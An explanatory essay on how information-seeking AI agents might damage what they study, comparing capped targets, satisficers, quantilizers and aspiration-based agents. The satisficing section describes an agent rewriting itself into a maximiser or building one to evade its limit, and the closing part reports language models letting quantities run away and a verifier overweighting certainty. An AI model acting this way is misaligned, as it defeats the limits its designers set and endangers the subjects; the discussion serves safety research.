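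The theorem's most important limitation here is its assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption is standard, and Nayebi and Cifuentes also make it, but Cohen and colleagues dropped it. The proof depends on it because the agent has to keep returning to an inflamed kidney to try the drug again. Nobody can turn a dissected kidney back into an intact one, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with only one kidney to study. It may apply roughly to kidneys in general, if the agent can always get another. The theorem also leaves open how the agent acquired its knowledge, which could have come from harmless scans or old records.

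Designers can reduce what a general agent needs to know by defining its goals in terms of what it observes. Cifuentes considers a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that does as well as possible must still know the hidden probabilities, because its goals refer to the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know those probabilities. An AI told to keep creatinine below a certain level therefore has less reason to look inside the kidney than one told to keep every filtering unit working.

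They can also limit what the agent has to be able to do. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that competence at a limited set of actions implies only a partial world model. In the paper's tests with a robot arm, a language model predicted the results only of moves that were likely to work, such as lifting a block with nothing on top of it. The robot had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than it did with a full model. The approach depends on judging correctly which moves will work. When the researchers introduced errors into that judgement, the robot failed badly even with a perfect simulator.

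Many researchers who build world models don't want a complete one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) endorses the view that the goal is "not to reproduce the world exhaustively". Breadth pushes a sufficient model towards a complete one, but a designer has considerable control over how far.

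### When a little information is worth nothing

The flare buyer would have stopped too soon if they had looked only one flare ahead. Looking one step ahead is safe in the lake, where the agency learns less from each fish than from the one before, but in other decisions it can fail at the first test. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing, even when a larger amount is well worth buying.

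Suppose a doctor thinks a kidney has an 80% chance of a mild disease, which is best left alone, and a 20% chance of a severe one, which needs an operation. The wrong choice costs $10,000. A test costs $100 and is right 75% of the time. If the test indicates the severe disease, the chance of it rises to 43%. The mild disease is still more likely, so the doctor leaves the kidney alone whatever the test shows, and one test alone is worth nothing. But if two independent tests both indicate the severe disease, its chance rises to 69% and the doctor operates.

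| Tests bought in advance | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| 2 | $625 | $200 | $425 |
| 4 | $1,070 | $400 | $670 |
| 6 | $1,360 | $600 | $760 |
| 8 | $1,554 | $800 | $754 |
| 10 | $1,686 | $1,000 | $686 |

An agent that looks only one test ahead never buys the first test. One patient in five then goes without a necessary operation, so stopping early can harm the subject. An agent that considers whole plans might test once and repeat the test only if the first result indicates the severe disease. It would expect to pay $135 for information worth $625.

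Radner and Stiglitz studied information that increases smoothly, like a single test that gradually becomes more accurate. The doctor would ignore such a test until it was right more than 80% of the time. Its value would then climb steadily, reaching $2,000 for a perfect test. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why a weak test can be worthless. When there are only a few options, each is best over a range of beliefs, so a small change in belief usually leaves the same option best.

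One consequence is that people won't buy small quantities of information, according to *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001). If the doctor must choose the number of tests in advance, the best choice is two tests at $300 each and none at $320, and no price makes a single test the best choice. When testing does damage, a small change in price might therefore decide whether the subject is spared entirely or put through a whole series of tests.

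The same effect can spare some subjects when there are many. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that a learner trying to choose the best of many options that look identical often does better by ignoring some completely than by measuring them all equally.

Whitmeyer argues that the problem comes partly from inefficient tests. A different kidney test might give no result nine times in ten and reveal the truth the tenth time. Its expected information gain is only 0.07 bits, compared with 0.12 for the unreliable test, but it is worth $200 and the unreliable one is worth nothing. Whitmeyer proves that if a learner can always pick the most useful test with a given information content, even the first small amount of information has value and returns never increase, but real laboratories rarely offer such a choice.

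Chade and Schlee also describe a case in which the value of information never gives the learner a reason to stop. The learner picks a number $a$ of any size and receives $2a - sa^2$, where $s$ is either 0 or 1. If $s$ is 0, a larger $a$ always earns more, but if $s$ is 1, a large $a$ brings a large loss. Every observation that suggests $s$ is 0 justifies a larger $a$, so each further observation is worth more than the last. At any fixed price per observation, the learner would keep buying forever. This can't happen if the possible payoffs have an upper limit, so a designer can prevent it by capping the reward.

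### Pricing study without knowing the subject

An agent needs to know something about a subject before it can decide whether to study it further. The agency can't use the square-root formula without $\sigma$, and any error in $\sigma$ throws off $n$ by the same factor. If the agency thinks $\sigma$ is 0.1 when it is really 1, it tests 10 fish and its expected total loss is $1,010 instead of $200. If it thinks $\sigma$ is 10, it kills every fish in the lake.

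An overconfident agent may never discover its mistake. If the doctor had put the chance of the severe disease at 1%, even a perfect test would have seemed worth only $100. The doctor would have had no reason to pay that much for an unreliable test, and so would not have learned anything that might have corrected the estimate.

A small pilot study is often enough to avoid this. If mercury levels follow a bell curve, the agency can typically estimate $\sigma$ to within about 16% from 20 fish, and it can count those fish towards its final sample. The estimate can be rough, because testing twice or half as many fish as it should raises the agency's total loss by only 25%, although doubling the sample also doubles the number of fish killed.

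A pilot study helps less with the agent's starting probabilities. In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) find a compelling case for choosing a trial's size by its expected benefit when there are credible starting probabilities, but they observe that advocates of this approach have struggled to explain where those probabilities should come from. They instead use a theory that Wald published in 1950, which doesn't need starting probabilities, to look for trials that let doctors choose treatments with results within a set margin of the best possible.

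## Does a fixed accuracy target remove the pressure?

The health agency testing fish for mercury had to put a price on each fish, and if the price was zero, it had no reason to stop testing. A designer can avoid this with a *bounded-fidelity target*, which sets the required accuracy in advance and rewards nothing beyond it. If the agency will accept an error variance of 0.01 in its estimate of the average mercury level, it tests about 100 fish and stops, even if the price per fish is zero.

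The kidney reward that stopped rising at 800 units was a target of this kind. But a fixed target stays the same whether prices are high or low. When each fish really cost $25, the best number to test was 20, but an agency held to the target would still kill 100.

### How many bits a target requires

Information theory sets a minimum on how much information a description needs if its error is to stay within a given limit. Let $X$ be the facts, $\hat{X}$ the description, $d$ a measure of the error between them, and $D$ the largest average error allowed. The *rate-distortion function* is the smallest number of bits that will do:

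$$R(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\,D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, with error measured by its square, this becomes

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D < \sigma^2$$

and zero for any larger $D$. Suppose kidneys vary in length with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Guessing the average length for every kidney takes no bits. Describing a kidney's length with a typical error of 1 mm takes 3.3 bits, and with a typical error of one nanometre it takes 23. The number grows without limit as $D$ approaches zero, but it grows so slowly that a length to the nanometre needs less storage than three letters of text.

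Harm rises steeply as the target gets stricter because each additional bit requires testing more fish than the last. If harm were proportional to the number of bits, strict targets would be only a little worse than lax ones. Suppose the agency's uncertainty about the average in a very large lake and the variation of individual fish around that average both have a variance of 1. Testing $n$ fish then provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+n)$ bits.

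| Bits learned | Error variance left | Fish killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 15 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 63 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 255 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1,023 |

Each extra bit takes about four times as many fish. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar limit in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. For any agent whose measurements have bell-curve noise and limited strength, total information grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements, however cleverly the agent chooses the next one.

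The harm done in gaining one more bit of information varies between instruments. Making an X-ray image twice as sharp gives one more bit about the position of an edge but requires 16 times the dose, while a better ruler may give the same bit without any harm. A designer can therefore infer very little about the damage a target will cause from the number of bits in it.

### Letting the agent choose what to learn

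A designer may have no idea what $D$ should be. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, hand part of that choice to the agent. Their agent faces a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines: it repeatedly picks one of many options, each with an unknown average reward. Finding the very best option may take more information than it is worth, so the agent sets itself a *learning target*, an option that is easier to identify and nearly as good. It picks the target $\tilde{A}$ that minimises

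$$I(\mathcal{E};\tilde{A}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{r}(A_\star)-\bar{r}(\tilde{A}))^2\big]$$

The first term is the number of bits about the environment $\mathcal{E}$ that the agent needs to identify the target. The second is the squared shortfall in average reward $\bar{r}$ compared with the best option $A_\star$. The designer sets $\beta$, which determines how many bits a given shortfall is worth.

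Suppose 16 drugs are equally likely to be the best one for a patient, so identifying the best takes 4 bits. The drugs come in four families of four, and any other drug from the right family cures 10 percentage points fewer patients than the best one. Identifying only the family takes 2 bits, and using a standard drug from it gives an average squared shortfall of 0.0075. The agent prefers identifying the family to identifying the exact drug whenever $\beta$ is below about 267.

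As it learns, the agent recalculates its target. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws a sample of possible environments from its current beliefs.
2. For each one, it works out how likely each option should be to serve as the target, given $\beta$.
3. It picks one of the sampled environments at random and chooses an option using those probabilities.
4. It observes the reward and updates its beliefs.

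Arumugam and Van Roy compared this agent with Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one possible environment from its beliefs and takes the best option for it. They used bandits with up to 250 options, some with all-or-nothing rewards and others with bell-curve noise in the rewards. The agent chose almost at random when $\beta$ was near zero and behaved like Thompson sampling when $\beta$ was very large. Some values in between led it to settle early for a decent option. Others made it aim lower at first but still led it to the best option, with less lost reward along the way than Thompson sampling.

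*The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), by the same researchers, uses "the curse of curiosity" to describe how identifying a rich environment completely can take a prohibitive or even infinite number of bits. Its remedy is to ask for fewer bits, but it treats every bit alike, whether it comes from scanning the subject or cutting it open. In the paper's bandit experiments, trying an option leaves it unchanged, so they don't test measurements that use up the subject.

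Some researchers also have a reason to keep raising the target. Zhu and Van Roy study a bandit with an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, usually a negative one, and the agent sees only a noisy total for the switches it turns on. An agent that considers only the first 50 switches can never use more than 50 bits, while one that gradually considers more can keep improving forever. Developers who want such open-ended learning will replace each target with a stricter one, so a bounded target protects the subject only until it is replaced.

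### Models that only have to plan well

A designer can also define accuracy by what the model is for. Many planning programs give each state of the world a score, then repeatedly update it using the reward available now and the scores of the states that might come next. If $\pi$ is a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $v$ gives the current scores, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

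Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the weight on future rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model *value equivalent* if it gives the same updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and scores.

Such a model can be quite wrong. Suppose an operation has a 50% chance of curing a kidney, which scores 10, and a 50% chance of failing, which scores 0. A model that always predicts a partial recovery, which scores 5, gives the same average score and therefore the same update. The planner does just as well with this model, even though it misdescribes every operation.

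The false model is no longer equivalent if the planner also has to track the risk of dialysis. Suppose that risk is 0 after a cure, 100% after a failure and 10% after a partial recovery. The real average is then 50%, but the false model gives 10%. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly such requirements narrow the choice of models. Describing a kidney with 20 states and five treatments takes 1,900 separate probabilities. If the policies cover all five treatments, $k$ independent sets of scores leave at most $2{,}000 - 100k$ of these probabilities free, so with 20 sets only the true model remains.

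In three small test environments, models trained for value equivalence usually led to better decisions than models trained to predict what happened next, especially when the models had little capacity. Both kinds of model learned from data produced by random actions. This matters here because the value equivalence principle defines what a model should keep but not how to collect the data.

The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), shows that the collapse to the true model can be avoided by requiring a model to give the right long-run value for each policy, instead of the right update for every possible score. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers all policies, and planning with any of them still gives the best policy. For instance, a model can ignore the background of an image if it never affects the reward. This holds for one fixed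 reward, so a kidney AI with a single well-defined job could leave a great deal unmodelled, but one that must serve any future reward could not.

### Choosing the error measure

Someone still has to decide which errors count. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a model for predicting whether a drawer will open can leave out the drawer's texture but not its latch. A model that is good enough for ranking actions may also be useless for estimating forces.

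Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much this choice can matter. Their simulated agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the numbers describing its world affected the task and six, such as the colour of an object, did not. Two models of that world had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were in the irrelevant numbers, and 37% of the time with the model whose errors were mostly in the relevant ones. In a second task, colour showed which of two goals was active and which was a hazard, so errors in colour that had been harmless became serious.

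The two models would have scored about equally against a target for total error. To meet that target, an agent might dissect a kidney for details that no treatment depends on, or stop before learning the one detail that matters. Wang and colleagues could avoid this because they had built the world and knew which numbers were relevant. They also tried estimating relevance from a learned model instead, and reported a negative result.

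Finding out what an agent can safely ignore may take dangerous experiments. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies rate-distortion theory to the memory of language-model agents. Two histories can share a memory slot if a single action is nearly the best for both. On a test of long conversations, this method recovered 83% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 66% for a memory organised by similarity. But the version with a mathematical guarantee first has to try every action many times in each situation it meets. That is harmless in a conversation, but if the agent were studying kidneys, some of the actions it had to try would be operations.

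An error measure can also go wrong when a program estimates it from samples. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found this in a family of training scores that includes the one behind MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If a model predicts several possible outcomes, the score adds the variance of its predictions to its real error:

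$$\text{expected score} = \text{error}^2 + \text{variance of the model's predictions}$$

For the operation on the kidney, the true model has no error, but its predictions of 10 and 0 have a variance of 25, so it scores 25. A model that wrongly predicts that the result is always worth 4 scores 1. Because lower scores are better, training would choose the wrong model. Voelcker and colleagues correct the score by estimating the variance and subtracting it. Models that predict only one outcome avoid this particular problem.

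### The cheapest way to reach the target

Suppose the designer has chosen a good error measure and a modest target. The target limits how much accuracy the agent has reason to seek, but it doesn't restrict how the agent reaches that accuracy.

A tiny penalty for electricity was enough to protect the kidney from an agent that had already passed its target of 800 units. But the same sort of penalty gives an agent that starts from zero a reason to dissect the kidney. Scanning the kidney to 800 units takes 40 hours, while dissecting it takes 5. If each hour reduces a reward of 1 by 0.0001, the agent gets 0.9960 for scanning and 0.9995 for dissecting.

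The target still helps, because a penalty for cutting of just over 0.0035 would make scanning the better choice, whereas the completeness reward needed a penalty of more than 0.10. This advantage shrinks if harmless methods can't reach the target. With a target of 950 units and a reward that rises steadily towards it, cutting to get the last 50 units adds 0.053 to the reward. If the designer gives no reward until the agent meets the whole target, cutting adds the entire reward. A gradual reward is therefore safer than an all-or-nothing one when nobody knows how close to the target scanning can get.

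Current research on sufficient models also leaves open how the model is built. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots to keep only the features that matter for a task. To find those features, a robot disturbs its surroundings, for example by lifting two cubes to see which is heavier. It favours the actions that best reveal hidden differences, without accounting for any damage they cause. The finished model is small, but the robot builds it much as an agent rewarded for information gain would.

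In brain mapping, even a limited target can require slicing up the brain. According to the review *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, electron microscopy is so far the only technique that has produced complete wiring maps of whole brains. A researcher who wanted to map only the connections, not the chemistry, would therefore still have to cut the brain apart.

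SmartEM, a system developed at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, applies the idea of sufficiency to this work. *Analysis of smart imaging runtime* describes how the microscope first scans a slice quickly, a neural network picks out the regions that need more detail, and the microscope rescans only those regions slowly. Harvard's *Want to speed brain research?* reports that this cut the scanning time for a roundworm from about 1,400 hours to 200. Jeff Lichtman, one of the researchers, says the resulting wiring diagram is identical.

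SmartEM therefore saves microscope time by not collecting a lot of useless detail, but it doesn't spare the worm, which was already sliced before the first scan. The team hopes that cheaper scanning will let many more laboratories map brains, in which case researchers will probably slice more of them.

### Proving that the target has been met

A designer can reward the agent when the agent's own estimate of its error falls below $D$. This needs no further measurements, but the estimate may be wrong. The agency that mistook a standard deviation of 1 for 0.1 would report that it had met its target after testing a single fish. The designer could instead compare the answer with the truth, but for the average in a lake that means testing every fish.

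Kidney researchers have faced this problem. They can count the filtering units in an animal's kidney with MRI, after injecting a form of the iron-carrying protein ferritin that sticks to the filters. To check the early scans, they dissolved kidneys in acid or cut them into sections and counted the units directly. This destroyed those kidneys, but the results gave researchers grounds to trust scans of kidneys they left whole.

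How many they must destroy depends on how much proof they want. Suppose a designer wants to be 95% sure that a scan misses its accuracy target in no more than 1% of kidneys. If the scan is right every time, the designer needs to dissect 299 of them, because a scan that failed 1% of the time would pass that many checks with a probability of just under 5%:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes 2,995 kidneys. These figures don't depend on $D$, so even a very loose accuracy target can use up thousands of kidneys if the designer demands strict enough proof.

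Anyone who invents a less destructive way to map a brain faces the same difficulty. To show that the new scan had found the right synapses, they would need to slice at least some of the scanned brains.

Checks on other subjects are less useful when the one being studied is unusual. A scan tested on hundreds of ordinary flies might still go wrong on the fly whose right optic lobe lacked a type of neuron, especially if the software had learned to expect that type. An agent rewarded only for proof about this fly would have a reason to cut it open even if the scan was already right.

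Designers can accept weaker evidence instead. The papyrologists who read PHerc. 1667 relied on agreement between repeated runs and between readers to check the text, so nobody had to unroll the scroll. But repeated runs can share the same mistake, so a designer who wants to keep the scroll closed has to accept that risk or wait for a better scan.

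## Does an agent that accepts "good enough" stop there?

A cap on the reward doesn't change how the agent chooses. It still takes whichever action scores highest, so it will cut open a kidney if doing so scores even slightly higher. A designer could instead build an agent that accepts an option that is good enough, without checking whether another is better.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, named this way of choosing *satisficing* in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). A satisficer searches only until it finds an option that meets its standard. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings and works out the best possible choice. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that reaching the standard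 changes what the searcher does next, so satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to finding the best option.

Suppose an agent must learn at least 900 of 1,000 facts about a kidney. Its options, in the order it considers them, are blood tests, which reveal 300 facts, a quick scan (700), a full scan (900) and dissection (1,000). It stops at the full scan and never considers dissection. If it had searched in the reverse order, it would have dissected the kidney, because dissection would have been the first acceptable option. A satisficer has no reason to prefer or avoid dissection, so the kidney's safety depends on the order of the search.

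### A satisficer that becomes a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, raised a more serious problem in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer accepts any plan whose *expected* score reaches the target. With a target of 900 facts, it would accept the full scan, but also a dissection with a 90% chance of revealing all 1,000 facts and a 10% chance of ruining the sample and revealing none.

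If the agent can rewrite its own program, one of its possible plans is to turn itself into a maximiser. With $U$ for the score,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent maximises}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent satisfices}]$$

A maximiser can follow any plan the satisficer could have followed, or a better one. So if the satisficer can reach its target, it can also do so by turning itself into a maximiser. Rewriting a line of its code may be easier than working out a detailed plan for studying the kidney, so the agent may well find the rewrite first and become a maximiser, which won't stop at 900 facts.

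Despite the post's title, this shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it wants to. If the full scan already meets the target, both options are acceptable. But a commenter called BruceyB found a case in which only the rewrite is acceptable. Here is that case, adapted to the kidney.

1. There is a 50% chance that the kidney is badly scarred, in which case the agent can learn 800 facts whatever it does.
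2. Otherwise, a full scan reveals 900 facts and dissection reveals 1,000.
3. If the agent remains a satisficer and finds a healthy kidney, it accepts the scan. Its expected total is the average of 800 and 900, or 850, which misses the target.
4. If it becomes a maximiser, it dissects the healthy kidney. Its expected total is the average of 800 and 1,000, or 900, which meets the target.

The problem arises because the target is an average over good and bad luck, so the agent has to make up for scarred kidneys by learning more from healthy ones. If the target were lowered to 850, the agent would not need to rewrite anything.

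A designer might add a rule that the expected score must never later fall below the target. A reply under Armstrong's post points out that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that it would never receive evidence that lowered the score. This would protect the kidney, but the agent would also refuse a harmless scan that might reveal a mistake in its model.

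Forbidding the agent to change its own code isn't enough, because it could still build a separate maximiser or hand the kidney to one. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that maximises a capped score, because that agent is already a maximiser.

### Removing the last doubt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection in *Superintelligence* (2014) applies to an agent that maximises the probability that it has met a modest goal. Such an agent will keep checking, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded.

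Suppose a designer asks for a list of the 900 facts that scans can reveal, with at least 99% of the entries correct. This seems to give the agent no reason to cut. After one scan, there is a 10% chance that random noise has left too many errors in the list. Each further scan lets the agent correct some of these errors and makes that chance ten times smaller. There is also a 0.1% chance that the scanner has a hidden flaw, which would cause the same errors in every scan.

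| Scans | Chance that the list falls short |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.101% |

A sixth scan would reduce the remaining doubt by less than 0.001 percentage points. Dissection would expose any flaw in the scanner and let the agent correct the list, reducing the doubt by about 0.1 points. An agent that cares only about the probability of success will therefore dissect the kidney, even though a working scanner could have revealed everything on the list.

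The pressure to cut is weak, though. If meeting the standard earns a reward of 1, a penalty above about 0.001 for cutting is enough to prevent it. The danger is greater when the agent has more reason to doubt its scans, as it might with an unusual kidney.

Checking raises the probability of success only if the agent can still fix the errors it finds. Suppose the designer locks the list before the agent dissects the kidney. Dissection would raise the agent's confidence in the list to nearly 100% in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lower it to nearly zero in the other. The probability that the list meets the standard would still average 99.9%, so the agent would gain nothing by dissecting the kidney, though the designer would have to accept an occasional bad list.

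A satisficer that needs only to be 99% sure can stop after three scans, when its doubt is down to 0.2%, so Bostrom's objection doesn't apply to it. But it could still have chosen dissection at the start, since that also meets the standard.

### Choosing at random from a trusted range

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit this risk in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted range of actions, each with a probability, such as the studies human researchers might run and how often they would run each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random.

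Suppose the range contains 1,000 equally likely studies, one of which destroys the kidney. With $q = 0.01$, the agent keeps the top 10. If the score rewards detail, the destructive study is probably among them. A maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest, but the quantilizer chooses it one time in ten.

The general bound takes only a few steps.

1. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted range.
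2. The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of $q$.
3. To make their probabilities add up to 1 again, the agent divides each by $q$. It chooses a kept action with probability $p(a)/q$ and any other with probability 0.
4. Adding this up over all the destructive actions gives

$$P(\text{destructive}) \;\le\; \frac{p(\text{destructive})}{q} = \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 10\%$$

By the same reasoning, a quantilizer limits any kind of harm, even kinds that nobody thought to include in the score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is at most 10 times that from relying on the trusted range itself, and with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times. No other way of choosing achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee.

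Armstrong's objection is also weaker against quantilizers, because turning into a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If human researchers would hand a kidney to a completeness-seeking AI only one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most one time in 10,000. Bostrom's objection is weaker too, because even if dissection ranked first for removing doubt, the agent would choose it no more than 10% of the time.

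A 10% risk is high for a kidney that someone needs, and the risk grows if the agent chooses repeatedly. The table assumes that one study in 1,000 is destructive and that the agent makes each choice independently.

| Fraction kept ($q$) | Highest risk in one study | Highest risk over ten studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the researchers) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 65% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

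The guarantee is weaker when a quantilizer chooses a whole programme of ten studies at once. About 1% of programmes in the trusted range include the destructive study. If those are also the most informative 1%, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is almost certain to pick one. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, but the method still needs to start from a range of actions that is safe enough.

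That range is the main weakness. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption that people may forget to penalise some failures but ought to remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Brain mappers don't regard slicing a brain as a mistake, because they do it in nearly every study. With $p$ close to 1, the bound doesn't protect the brain.

If the range contains no destructive studies, a quantilizer never runs one. But whoever sets the range then has to keep destructive studies out of it. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could practically build.

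*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also supports the underlying idea that an agent can improve on trusted behaviour if it doesn't stray too far from it. The paper proves that a flawed reward can still be useful if a soft constraint keeps the agent close to a base set of policies, even when the same reward would lead a very capable, unconstrained agent to catastrophe.

### Aiming for a range

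Armstrong's satisficer can become a maximiser because a higher score is always acceptable. A score that is too high could instead count as a failure. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), by Dima, Fischer, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, describes an *aspiration-based agent*, whose goal is to bring the expected total of some measure within a given range. For a single measure, the method works like this.

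1. For each situation, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach.
2. It picks a candidate action, by any method the designer likes.
3. If that action would take the expected total outside the range, the agent mixes it with one that pulls the other way. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that bring the average back inside.
4. After seeing the result, it sets a new range for the next step, so that the plan as a whole still meets the original goal.

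If the goal is to learn between 850 and 900 facts about the kidney, becoming a maximiser would bring the total to 1,000 and miss it. The agent also has no need to keep checking, because the goal concerns an average and not certainty. But an average can hide a great deal. Suppose the agent picks dissection as its candidate and balances it with the quick scan, which reveals 700 facts. It can then dissect the kidney with a probability of two thirds:

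$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 700 = 900$$

Dima and colleagues intend designers to use the freedom in step 2 to make the agent safer. One suggestion is to favour actions that make the total less variable. The gamble above has a standard deviation of about 141 facts and the full scan has none, so this rule would favour the scan. They also suggest staying close to a default policy learned from people, and avoiding situations from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. But another suggestion is to favour actions with a high expected information gain when the agent's world model is imperfect. In a laboratory, that could bring back the pressure to dissect.

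Maximising the safety criteria could also cause problems, so Dima and colleagues recommend combining them into a score that makes some actions more likely without determining which one the agent takes. Nobody has yet worked out how much weight each criterion should have.

The method also assumes that the agent already has a model of its world, including the probability of every result of every action, which fits poorly with an agent whose job is to build such a model. Dima and colleagues also assume that the agent can never return to a situation it has left, though this suits irreversible acts like dissection. They could not prove how long one part of the preparation takes, but their numerical experiments were encouraging. For agents that must learn about their world as they go, they report only preliminary results with a single measure.

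The method can handle several measures at once. A designer could ask for 850 to 900 facts and no more than a gram of tissue removed, but these limits too would hold only on average.

### Language models with a limit to respect

These designs all assume that the agent follows its rule for choosing, but a language model may understand a limit and then ignore it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks. None of the tasks was about learning, but two had a target that the model could overshoot.

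In the simpler of those two, the models had to keep one quantity near its target while random changes pushed it up or down, and both largely succeeded. In the other, they had to manage two independent quantities, and both models often let one of the quantities grow without limit. The models received a reward after every step, and the reward fell when a quantity moved too far above or below its target.

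In one run, GPT-4o mini was already 287 units above one of its two targets at step 28. From step 31, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325, which took that quantity 10,984 units above its target. It kept the other quantity within about ten units of its target for most of that time.

A third task had no upper limit, but each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last, so the best strategy was to divide ten units a step fairly evenly between two goods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly but put everything into the first good from step 11 on, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably, though GPT-4o mini still made the same mistake in at least one run with the hint.

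Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give overall failure rates, and some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures start at different steps and a run that favours the first good cancels out one that favours the second. That is a fair reason to look at individual runs, but readers still can't tell how common the problem is. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

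These models lost reward by missing the standard, whereas Armstrong's and Bostrom's objections concern agents that find clever ways to meet one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, or may fall back on maximising when it is confused. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the first explanation, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several objectives.

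Other tests also show models losing track of goals. Pihlakas and colleagues point to slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and others, in which language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill nets with one kind of sea animal and sometimes do better to abandon a net. Qwen3 32B persisted too long, about as much as people do. *Technical Report* (2025) tested agents in runs of up to 140,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The longer agents had spent on an intermediate goal, the further the goals they said they were following strayed from their instructions.

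The closest parallel to Bostrom's agent is a verifier in a team of language-model agents, described in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The verifier gave too much weight to admitting only answers that were beyond doubt, at the expense of the team's overall task. It could only delay an answer, but a verifier with access to a laboratory could order another biopsy.

An AI that had to reach a set accuracy while keeping the kidney's blood flow within a healthy range would have two targets to manage at once. The *BioBlue* models managed a single target well but did badly when they had two.

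## Can the subject be protected directly?

A rule that an AI must keep a kidney's blood flow healthy limits how the AI studies the kidney but doesn't limit how much it is rewarded for learning. People have regulated their own research this way for decades, partly because policing what researchers do is easier than policing what they want to know.

### Rules for human researchers

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) places three duties on people who experiment on animals. Researchers must *replace* live animals wherever another method is scientifically satisfactory, *reduce* the number of animals to the minimum that the project's objectives allow, and *refine* their methods and the animals' care to limit suffering. The British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch had proposed these duties in 1959.

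The duty to replace animal methods becomes stricter as alternatives improve. An authorisation can last five years, but according to *Implementation of alternatives during the course of an authorised project*, researchers must stop using an animal method once a replacement becomes available, even if their authorisation covers it. A similar rule for the Herculaneum scrolls would have banned unrolling them to read the text as soon as scanning worked.

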